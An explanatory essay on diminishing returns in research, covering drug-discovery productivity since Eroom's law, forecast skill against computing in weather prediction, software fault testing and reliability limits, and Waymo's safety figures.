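If small differences in validity matter this much, a modest fall in average validity could cancel huge improvements in speed. Scannell and Bosley suspect that this happened because good tests fell out of use once they had led to effective drugs. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted results in people well, so companies used them to find effective drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, which leaves companies little reason to use the tests again. Tests for Alzheimer's disease or advanced cancers predict badly and produce few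 cures, so researchers go on using them for decades.

The industry has also lost its best test, which was to try compounds on patients early. Doctors discovered every major class of antidepressants by watching what compounds did in people. As Scannell puts it, "people are a pretty good model of people." Stricter ethical standards and rules ended much of this early testing, for good reason.

This clarifies the common explanation that researchers have picked the low-hanging fruit. They have used up the diseases with good tests, but chemists haven't run out of molecules, and there seem to be plenty of untried targets.

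The claimed fall in average validity is still a hypothesis, and it is very hard to check because nobody can give hundreds of untested compounds to patients just to calibrate a mouse experiment. The calculation shows that a small fall would be enough, but it doesn't show that one occurred. Genetics provides some indirect support. According to The Century of Biology, drugs whose mechanism is supported by human genetic data are about two to three times as likely to succeed, as one would expect if better evidence about people leads to better choices.

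Building better tests is also a poor investment for a company. Once it publishes early trial results, competitors learn which target works and can develop their own drugs for it without paying for the test that found it. New molecules, by contrast, get strong patents, so companies have an incentive to spend too much on molecules and too little on ways of judging them.

### Since 2010

The rapid decline stopped around 2010. In 2020 Scannell and three co-authors from the Boston Consulting Group published *Breaking Eroom's Law*. According to a summary by Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020) in *Journal Club*, the paper found that costs appeared to have stabilised over the previous decade. Approvals, previously 20 to 30 a year, had roughly doubled. Scannell credits part of this to genetics, which has made it easier to build good tests for some rare diseases and to find patients with the matching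 fault.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap*, a 2024 review, covered the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 trials between 2012 and 2023. It found some stabilisation, but too many drugs were still failing in late trials, where failure costs the most. It concluded that a lasting turnaround "remains elusive."

The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to SCI's *The FDA approved these 46 new drugs in 2025*. In 2026 it had approved 57 by 24 November, according to Laafon's *FDA New Drug List 2026* (2026), more than in any full year since 2018. One high year is weak evidence of a new trend, since approvals also rose by 18 from 2022 to 2023 and then fell in each of the next two years.

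The average cost to large companies of taking a drug from discovery to launch has kept rising, from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025, according to Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*. American consumer prices rose by about half over that time, and after adjusting for this, the cost of a drug still rose by roughly half. If Eroom's law had continued, the real cost would have more than tripled. The comparison is rough because Deloitte changed its sample from 12 companies to 20.

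Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat" since 2010. His count covers the whole industry, while Deloitte's covers only the largest companies, which may explain some of the difference. By either measure, returns are no longer falling nearly as fast as they once did, but they have not recovered from the hundredfold fall.

Dollar figures are hard to compare between studies. The 2024 review gives more than $3.5 billion per drug, Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion, and other estimates go as low as $161 million. Some estimates include only the direct costs of a successful drug, while others add the cost of failed drugs and the profit investors could have made elsewhere. The trend within one series of estimates is therefore more informative than the dollar amount in any of them.

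### AI and the same old tests

AI has not yet made much difference to these totals. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026) found that the promised savings in time and cost had not appeared at scale, and attributed this to companies running small, separate pilot projects.

Some AI-designed drugs have reached human trials. One is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for a lung-scarring disease, using AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained about 98 millilitres of lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients, split into four groups, and many drugs that do well at this stage fail in larger trials.

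The Century of Biology, written by an investor in early biotech companies, argues that AI could improve returns for small companies first. These companies pay for discovery and early trials, and usually sell a promising drug before the most expensive trials. According to the essay, work before human trials makes up about 30% of the costs through mid-stage trials, so faster discovery would matter more to a small company than one would expect from the 7% figure. The essay also says that AI biotechs already have greater clinical success, but it relies on the companies' own reports.

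Scannell and Singh are more sceptical. Some early AI companies chose laboratory tests that were easy to automate and produced a lot of data, even if they predicted human disease badly. Running a bad test faster produces more false positives, which then fail in expensive trials. In the table above, these companies moved to the right along the top row.

AI could also help a company move down the table. Scannell is more hopeful about companies that start with realistic biology or human data and use AI to learn more from it. Noetik, for example, trains its models on human tissue samples, but realistic data can be slow and expensive to collect. The best evidence that AI was changing the economics would be a lower failure rate in large, late-stage trials, which Deloitte considers the biggest cause of rising costs.

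### What an approval is worth

In Eroom's law, every drug counts equally, whether it helps a few hundred people or a hundred million. According to RTTNews' *Novel Drugs Approved By The FDA In 2025*, half of the 46 drugs approved that year were for rare diseases. The number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen since 2010, so the rise in approvals exaggerates the improvement for patients as a whole. But for people with a rare disease and no other treatment, one of these drugs may be worth more than several new drugs for a common illness.

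The FDA's yearly count also leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, which a different part of the agency approves. So it does not include the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which helped billions of people return to normal life.

Ranking companies by how much their drugs earn gives a different order, but a few drugs largely determine it. AbbVie had the lowest success rate of the 18 companies that Schuhmacher and colleagues studied, at 8.1%, but it also sold Humira, a treatment for arthritis and other immune diseases that earned nearly $200 billion between 2002 and 2023.

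The latest example is the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. Deloitte estimates that the yearly return large companies can expect on the R&D behind their late-stage drugs fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, and had recovered to 7.0% by 2025. Excluding GLP-1 drugs and related combinations, the return was 2.9% in 2025, down from 3.8% a year earlier.

These returns depend on sales forecasts, and a drug can earn a lot because it is expensive. The healthy years of life that new drugs add would be a better measure of what research achieves. Scannell thinks nobody can measure them very precisely, because doctors may take decades to learn how best to use a new drug, and other treatments change in the meantime.

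## Weather forecasts and the computing behind each extra day

Progress is easier to measure in weather forecasting than in medicine, because forecasters can compare every forecast with the weather that followed. Each decade since the 1980s, useful forecasts have reached about one day further ahead, and the computers that produce them have become about 100 times as powerful. In 2023, neural networks trained on past weather began to match the older physics-based models with a tiny fraction of the computing.

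### From observations to a forecast

A physics-based forecast begins with measurements from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft. A large forecasting centre uses about 10 million of them a day, according to *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015). The measurements leave gaps, especially for winds in the tropics, so the centre takes its latest forecast for the current hour and adjusts it to fit the new measurements, giving more weight to the reliable ones. This produces the starting state, an estimate of the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity everywhere in the atmosphere.

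A computer then divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each cell will change over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation from the new state until it reaches the end of the forecast. In 2015 the main model at ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had about two million columns of cells, 16 km apart, and moved forward in ten-minute steps. A ten-day forecast took 1,440 steps, or nearly 3 billion column calculations. Many clouds are smaller than a 16-km cell, so the model used approximate formulas for their average effect.

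A finer grid needs fewer approximations but much more computing. Halving the horizontal spacing quadruples the number of columns, because it doubles the number in each direction. The time step generally has to halve too, because the calculation can break down if the weather crosses several cells in one step. That doubles the number of steps, so the forecast needs eight times as much computing, or 16 times as much if the number of vertical layers also doubles.

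ECMWF reduced its grid spacing from 210 km in 1979 to 9 km in 2016, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). The new grid is about 23 times finer, and that change alone required roughly 23³, or 12,000, times as much computing. Many forecasters would like a 1-km grid, which could represent mountains and large storm clouds much better. With extra layers and variables, it would require another 2,000-fold increase in computing.

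### Why small errors grow

No forecast starts from an exactly correct state of the atmosphere. A small error in the position of one storm changes the predicted winds around it, which changes where the next storm forms, and the forecast drifts further from the real weather.

Suppose that errors double every d days, and that a forecast stops being useful when its error reaches E. If the starting error is ε, the forecast is useful for t days, where

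ε × 2^(t/d) = E, so t = d × log₂(E/ε)

Halving the starting error extends a useful forecast by the time errors take to double, however accurate the forecast already was. If errors double every two days, a centre with useful eight-day forecasts has to halve its starting error to reach ten days, quarter it to reach twelve and cut it to an eighth to reach fourteen. The length of a useful forecast therefore grows logarithmically as the starting error shrinks, with no upper limit.

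In 1969 the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that forecasts are harder to extend than this, because errors grow faster in small features than in large ones. An error in a thunderstorm can grow in hours, while an error in a weather system thousands of kilometres wide takes days. Even a tiny error soon spoils the forecast of the smallest features, then spreads to slightly larger ones, and so on up to the whole weather map. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

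A simple sum shows why it could create a ceiling. In a common model of turbulence, the time errors take to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is proportional to size^(2/3). Each step down to half the size therefore takes only 63% as long (2^(−2/3) ≈ 0.63). Suppose the last step, up to the largest weather systems, takes five days. The step before it takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0, then 1.2, and the sum of all the steps, however many there are, is

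5 / (1 − 0.63) = 13.5 days

A centre that measured smaller and smaller features would gain less time from each improvement and never get past 13.5 days. The five days are an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, but there is a ceiling whenever the steps keep getting shorter in this way. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, explain that the limit might disappear if small features held a much smaller share of the wind's energy, because errors in them would no longer grow faster than errors in larger ones.

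Lorenz's model also left out some important processes, including the one that makes large storms outside the tropics intensify. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace the popular figure of two weeks to a different source, a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model.

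### Two weeks or a month

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit with ECMWF's 9-km model, which they assumed was perfect. For each of six starting dates, they ran ten forecasts from slightly different starting states, first with differences as large as the real uncertainty and then with differences a tenth as large. Useful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes currently reach about ten days, and the smaller starting errors extended that by up to five days. A tenfold reduction is about 3.3 halvings, so a gain of five days means that errors double every 1.5 days or so on average.

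In one example, two of these forecasts started out nearly identical, but after 15 days they differed from each other about as much as from the real weather. Neither included the cold spell that hit northern Europe in January 2016.

Other simulations described by Vonich and Hakim put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. The limit also depends on what people want to predict. Bauer and colleagues give a limit of hours to days for small-scale events, about a month for large weather patterns and about a season for changes in the global circulation.

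Vonich and Hakim reached 33 days, but with the help of hindsight. They used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that learned to predict the weather from past examples. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the actual weather, calculated how much each number in the starting state had contributed to the error, and adjusted the numbers to reduce it. Repeating this many times cut the average squared error at ten days by 86%. A smaller set of forecasts, optimised over 32 days, kept some skill for 33 days and stayed above the usual threshold for a useful forecast until day 27.5.

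Forecasters can't use this method for tomorrow's weather, because it requires data on the actual outcome. Vonich and Hakim present it as proof that such starting states exist. But when they put the same states into Pangu-Weather, a neural network from Huawei, the largest drop in error was 21%, at day four, so much of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

Neural networks also provide only weak evidence about the limit. The butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow explosively, is supposed to cause the limit, but *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that such errors don't grow explosively in learned weather models as they do in physics-based ones.

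The two results may still be compatible. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues mathematically that the 14-day limit applies to the complete state of the atmosphere. A forecast of only the slower, larger patterns leaves out the fastest-growing errors, so it can extend further ahead. The GraphCast version in the 33-day experiment used a coarse grid, about 110 km at the equator, and predicted only large-scale weather. For local weather on a particular day, the best estimate of the limit still seems to be two to three weeks.

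### One day per decade

The standard measure of forecast skill is how well forecasts predict the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Forecasters correlate the predicted departures from normal height with the actual ones, and usually consider a forecast useful if the correlation is above 60%. Zhang and colleagues report that, by this measure, ECMWF extended its useful forecasts from seven days to about ten in 30 years. Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier.

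Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. In 2016, five-day forecasts of an Atlantic storm's position had a smaller average error than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

Computing power at forecasting centres grew tenfold about every five years, so each extra day came with about 100 times as much computing. But some of the gain came from better data. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, used to be clearly worse than those for the north. They caught up around 1999, when centres found better ways to use satellite measurements. Bauer and colleagues say it is hard to separate the contributions of computing and data, because better models also let centres use more observations.

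Forecast scores are still improving. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the six-day forecast had its lowest average error so far in both hemispheres. The share of temperature forecasts with large errors, roughly 5°C or more, fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. They saw no clear recent gain in one long-running measure, the number of days before the correlation falls below 80%, partly because some years are easier to predict than others. An upgrade in November 2024 improved scores by several percent. The gain for upper-air forecasts was the largest from a single upgrade since 2011, according to Haiden and Chevallier in *Forecast performance 2025*.

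### A third of a degree for ten times the computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso tried to measure what the computing itself had bought. They collected records of the computers used by NOAA, the American weather agency, since the 1950s, and compared them with the average error in its forecasts of daily high and low temperatures. Three days ahead, that error fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The line that best fits the data is

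error = 5.00 − 0.33 × log₁₀(computing power)

so ten times as much computing went with an error one third of a degree smaller. NOAA's computing power grew about 48% a year, or tenfold every six years, which kept the improvement fairly steady.

The same pattern appeared in the other fields they studied. A tenfold increase in computing went with 242 more rating points for chess programs and 246 for Go programs. It also went with 6.7 more points out of 100 for predictions of protein shapes, though they had computing figures for only five protein systems.

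Computing explained 94% of the variation in NOAA's three-day errors and 73% at seven days. But almost anything that grew steadily over those decades, including the number of satellites, would fit nearly as well. Thompson and colleagues answer that NOAA runs experiments before it buys computers. For example, it can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to test whether doubling the computing would help. They add that agencies would be unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on machines that made no difference. These are good reasons to believe that computing improves forecasts, but they don't show that it caused 94% of the improvement in three-day forecasts.

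The straight line also can't continue forever, because nine more tenfold increases in computing would bring the three-day error to zero, which no real forecast can achieve. So far, though, each reduction of a third of a degree has removed a growing share of the remaining error, from 6% when the error was 5.8°F to 11% when it was 3.0°F.

### The complexity barrier

Long forecasts may be much harder to improve than short ones. Gros (2012), in *Pushing the complexity barrier*, analysed correlation scores from the German weather service and defined the error as the gap between the score and a perfect 1. The error of one-day forecasts had halved about every 10 years. At the rate of improvement he measured, halving the error of seven-day forecasts would take about 40 years.

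Gros assumed that computing power doubled every 1.5 years, as in Moore's law. Accuracy then grows as computing to the power 1.5/10 = 0.15 for one-day forecasts, and 1.5/40 = 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts. Halving the error therefore takes about 100 times as much computing for one-day forecasts (2^(1/0.15) ≈ 100) and about 100 million times as much for seven-day forecasts.

The exponent drops towards zero as a task becomes more complex, which he calls a complexity barrier. He describes the barrier as "not hard" because progress continues as long as people keep increasing the resources. His other example is life expectancy, which rose steadily in the leading country by 2.4 years per decade for well over a century, while health spending grew exponentially, at least in recent decades.

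The exponents are rough. Gros credits all the progress to computing and leaves out better observations and models, so computing alone would probably have achieved even less. Thompson and colleagues also found a much smaller difference between short and long forecasts. Each tenfold increase in computing reduced the temperature error by 0.33°F at three days and 0.30°F at seven. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure, since the same fraction of a degree is a smaller share of the larger error in a longer forecast. Gros's correlations are also for air pressure high above the ground, not temperature. In both studies, steady progress took exponential growth in computing, but the claim that the exponent falls sharply for longer forecasts depends mostly on Gros's choice of measure.

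Gros concludes that research agencies should prefer many small projects to a few large ones, because the first money spent on each project achieves the most. That works if the results of separate projects add up, but it is bad advice for a weather service, because ten poor forecasts of the same storm are less useful than one good one.

### Forecasts without the physics

A learned weather model skips most of this computing. Its developers train a neural network on about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its current state. They feed each prediction back in to get the next one. GraphCast moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps instead of the 1,440 in ECMWF's 2015 model.

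Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast well from past weather alone. One method is to find a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next, but by one estimate, cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, this would require 10³⁰ years of records. Neural networks need far less data because they learn how one state of the atmosphere generally leads to the next, and can apply what they learn from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere.

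The learned models Pangu-Weather and GraphCast were published in journals in 2023. On 25 February 2025 ECMWF began running its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), daily beside its physics-based model. ECMWF (2025) announced that each AIFS forecast uses about 1,000 times less energy than a physics-based one. In July it added a version that produces 51 forecasts from slightly different starting states to show how uncertain the forecast is. ECMWF released second versions of both in 2026 and reported that the new single-forecast model also predicted ocean waves and snow cover better than the physics-based model. *AICON* (2026) describes another global learned model in operational use.

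Haiden and Chevallier report that AIFS errors are typically 5% to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based model. For rain, this extends the forecast by half a day to a full day. Haiden and colleagues put the lead of learned models at about a third of a day for the large-scale flow high in the atmosphere. At the usual rate of one day per decade, these gains equal roughly three to ten years of progress. The reduction in computing is much larger, since a thousandfold increase in computing used to take 15 years.

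### Weak storms and missing butterflies

Learned models are worse at some of the most important weather. AIFS predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based model but underestimates the storms' strength. It also uses a 31-km grid, compared with 9 km for the physics-based model, which remains "indispensable" for fine detail, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. Magnusson's slides on the system's problems show false snowfall in AIFS forecasts, apparently developing after day ten. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which learned models did poorly on extremes unlike anything in their training records. A good average score can hide this because such events are rare.

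The missing butterfly effect may partly explain the good scores. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran four versions of Pangu-Weather with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. As the step shrank from 24 hours to one, small errors began to grow more like they do in physics-based models, but the time forecasts stayed useful fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. They argue that a model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small, fast features without simulating them, and so avoids the errors that simulating them would create. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, networks trained on complete data forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only those variables at longer intervals.

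The Pangu-Weather result has another possible cause. The one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run can add errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues noticed that this version produced too much small-scale variation, which may be a sign of those errors building up. Their tests on the simplified atmosphere support their explanation better, because all the networks had the same design and differed only in their training data.

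*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer learned models and concluded that future ones need stronger physical constraints to predict extremes reliably. Hassanzadeh and colleagues are less sure that such constraints would improve everyday forecasts. They note that even in physics-based models, finer grids bring diminishing returns for large-scale accuracy, partly because the additional small features they resolve make errors grow faster.

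### The old models behind the new ones

The thousandfold saving applies only to running the forecast. No complete measurements of the atmosphere exist for the last 40 years, so developers mostly train learned models on ERA5, a record that ECMWF made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. According to ECMWF's documentation, the second version of its 51-forecast system was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022, and then on the starting states from its daily forecasts and a test version of its newest physics-based model. AIFS also begins each new forecast from a starting state that the physics-based system prepares, and preparing it takes a large share of a traditional forecast's computing. The satellites still cost as much as before.

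Learned models therefore still benefit from improvements to physics-based ones. Haiden and colleagues found that the physics-based model tends to catch up unless developers retrain the learned models on newer starting states. Learned models produce forecasts with far less computing, but they depend on decades of spending on the physics-based models they are replacing.

ECMWF is also trying to do without the physics-based model altogether. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a network that predicts future observations directly from past ones and has produced forecasts several days ahead. If these become as accurate as AIFS forecasts, a centre could train and run a forecasting system without a physics-based model, though it would still need satellites.

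## Software faults and the cost of rare failures

Software testers tend to find the most troublesome faults first, because those faults cause failures most often. A fault is a mistake in a program, and a failure is when that mistake makes the program do the wrong thing. One fault may cause a failure every day, while another needs a combination of inputs that comes up once in a thousand years. A tester who uses the program like a customer will probably find the daily fault on the first day and never see the other. Each repair makes the program fail less often, so the next fault takes longer to find, and fixing it helps less.

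### Nine IBM products

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of nine of the company's most widely used software products, including an operating system and a database system. He examined several years of failure reports and worked out how often each fault would cause a failure for a single customer. He could study rare faults because so many customers ran the same software. A fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years for a single customer causes about one failure a year among 5,000 customers.

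Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, give his results, averaged here over the nine products.

| One customer meets the fault about once every | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
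| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, since a fault's share of failures depends on how often it occurs, and recalculating it gives the same figures. The rarest third of the faults cause less than 1% of the failures, while the most frequent 1.4% cause more than half. The nine products were also similar, with the rarest class making up between 31% and 34% of the faults in each.

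Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from fixing a few frequent faults early in a product's life. After that, a typical customer does better to wait until a fault causes trouble before having it fixed, because every fix can introduce a new fault. It is less clear how often fixes do this. Cobb and Mills say that Adams traced most failures to an earlier repair, but a later correction that cites Adams assumes that repairs are about 85% effective.

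How much a fix improves reliability also depends on how testers choose their tests. Some try to run every path through the program, so they are as likely to find a rare fault as a frequent one. Cobb and Mills calculated that the next fix improves reliability 21 times as much if testers instead imitate real use. Working directly from the table gives a figure nearer 30.

### Ten times the testing

A short calculation shows how a wide spread of failure rates affects testing. If a fault causes λ failures per hour of use on average, and testers use the program as customers do, the chance that the fault stays hidden for t hours of testing is e^(−λt).

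Now suppose that the number of faults with a given rate is proportional to 1/λ, so that (k/λ)dλ faults have rates between λ and λ + dλ, where k is a constant. Every tenfold range of rates then contains the same number of faults, about 2.3k. Each fault that survives testing adds λ to the program's failure rate, so the total after t hours is

∫ λ × (k/λ) × e^(−λt) dλ = k ∫ e^(−λt) dλ = k/t

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Rarer faults do less harm, but each tenfold step down in rate brings in just as many of them, and the failure rate falls only in proportion to the testing.

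If k is 10, the program has about 23 faults in each tenfold range.

| Total testing (hours) | Average time between failures (hours) | Faults fixed in this step | Extra testing per fault (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | – | – |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 390 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 23 | 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 23 | 39,000 |

Each tenfold gain in reliability takes ten times as much testing. Returns measured in time between failures therefore don't diminish, but finding each fault takes ten times as much testing as in the previous step.

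Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999), derived the k/t rule for large programs with methods from the physics of heat. They acknowledge that Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield had published a similar result in 1996. One version of the result assumes nothing about how failure rates are distributed among the faults. After t hours of testing, a fault with rate λ contributes λe^(−λt) to the expected failure rate, and this contribution is largest when λ is 1/t. A program that starts with N faults therefore can't have an expected failure rate above N/(2.718t).

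Real programs can improve more slowly than k/t for a long time while staying under that limit. As Brady and colleagues point out, Adams's data fit the 1/λ pattern only among the rarest faults. Among the more frequent ones, the number of faults rises faster than 1/λ as the rate falls. Suppose testers started with the faults in Adams's table and fixed each one perfectly the first time it caused a failure. Ten years of running the program would remove 5% of the faults and 62% of the failures. Going from 10 to 100 years would cut the remaining failure rate by a factor of 3.1, and going from 100 to 1,000 years by a factor of 5.2, compared with a factor of ten for each step under the simple rule.

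Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed a similar pattern in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. In 1964, James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, had found a comparable pattern in machines such as aircraft generators. Their failure rates fell as a power of total operating time, with an exponent of around a half, so a tenfold improvement took roughly 100 times as many hours. Duane's data came from hardware, so it can't confirm a theory about program faults, but engineers improved the machines in the same way, by running them and repairing whatever failed.

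Testing can also look more successful than it is. Brady and colleagues describe teams that improve a program quickly until new faults become scarce, then hand it to another tester who soon finds several important ones. The first team had found the faults only in the parts it tested, so Brady and colleagues suggest that different testers work in parallel.

### A billion hours without a failure

Regulators have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of airliner flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini considered it unreasonable to exempt software from a standard that applied to everything else.

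Nobody can run a test long enough to show that a program meets such a standard. Littlewood and Strigini considered a program that has run for some time without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. They showed that the chance of it running for a further t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the number of hours so far. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. To get even odds of a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run perfectly for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Someone with good reasons to trust the program could accept a shorter test, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test.

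Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, which is over a million years of testing for one copy of the system, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. They thought a company could rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

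They also checked whether engineers could extrapolate from early repairs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed its first few faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

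Some systems are extremely reliable, but people learn this from years of use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell company's American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

### Proof, redundancy and simplicity

Engineers can avoid the long wait by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof covers every possible input, including those that come up once in 5,000 years. NASA's Langley Research Center, where Butler worked, argued that life-critical software has to rely on such methods because testing can't measure its reliability.

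Cobb and Mills promoted a partial version called Cleanroom engineering. Programmers check their code by logical argument and never run it, and a separate team then tests it by imitating real use. IBM used some of these ideas for an electric typewriter with 63,000 lines of code, and after more than six years its millions of users had reported no software failure. Programmers who worked this way left two to five faults per thousand lines for later stages, compared with 10 to 30 with ordinary debugging. Leaving fewer faults lowers k in the formula above, so the same reliability takes less testing, as better seed raised the whole yield curve at Broadbalk. Cobb and Mills were selling the method and chose which projects to list, so the typical benefit was probably smaller.

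Proofs can contain mistakes, although checking them by computer makes this much less likely. A harder problem is that a proof is about a written description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no real problem for which proof gave practically complete assurance. That has changed for some small programs. In 2009 an Australian team finished a computer-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The program had only about 8,700 lines of code, but the proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

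Redundancy works very well for hardware. If three computers vote and each gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion, provided they fail independently. Separate teams could similarly write three versions of a program, but the versions may fail together because some inputs are hard for every programmer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million inputs, and Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed together far more often than they would by chance.

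A system that runs several versions of a program still fails less often than a single version, but it is hard to tell how much less. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could run the system for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently. According to Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, some industries use the technique widely even though experts still disagree about its benefits.

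Designers can also keep the critical part of a system simple. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend systems with few interacting components, so that engineers can carry out the proofs and reliability calculations. This is good advice where the task allows it, but every task needs some minimum complexity, and companies often choose software because it lets them add functions.

### Cheaper faults

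AI has made at least some faults much cheaper to find. In August 2025, at the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 security faults that the organisers had planted in widely used software. They fixed 43 of these and found 18 real faults as well. The average cost was about $152 per task. Companies often pay outside researchers thousands of dollars for one serious fault, but the comparison is loose because planted faults may be easier to find and a task is not the same as a fault.

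If AI only makes ordinary testing ten times cheaper, then under the k/t rule the same money buys one more tenfold gain in reliability, and the next tenfold gain costs ten times as much. An AI system that reads the code may do better, because it doesn't have to wait for a fault to cause a failure. The cost of finding a fault would then depend on how hard it is to recognise, and a fault that appears once in 5,000 years might cost no more to find than one that appears daily.

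By Adams's figures, most faults found this way would hardly matter to ordinary users, but they could be important for security because an attacker can deliberately supply the rare combination of inputs that triggers them.

### From a minivan to 271 million miles

Driverless cars also need extreme reliability, and reaching it took far longer than the first demonstrations might have suggested. Nobody can completely specify what a car might meet on the road. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. In 2004 DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. A year later five finished a 132-mile course. But Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in the suburbs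 of Phoenix.

Waymo's cars had two collisions serious enough to report to the police in their first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023). The next table compares Waymo's later record with human drivers'. The figures, including those in The Verge Today, Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer* and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, come from the company itself and count every crash, regardless of who was at fault.

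| Driverless miles so far | Data up to | Fewer crashes with any injury | Fewer crashes with serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | late 2023 | 85% | – |
| 22 million | June 2024 | 73% | – |
| 56.7 million | January 2025 | – | 85% |
| 170 million | December 2025 | 82% | 92% |
| 220 million | March 2026 | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | June 2026 | 82% | 95% |

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has stayed at 82% in the last three updates. Since the totals are cumulative, the newest 100 million miles must have been about as safe, by the same comparison, as the earlier ones. This could be a sign of diminishing returns, but Waymo was also adding cities, and its cars could not have avoided some of the remaining crashes.

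The improvement in serious crashes is less certain than it looks because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. One more crash would have lowered the reduction to 93%. The numbers for injury crashes are much larger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports 841 fewer, which implies about 185 instead of 1,025.

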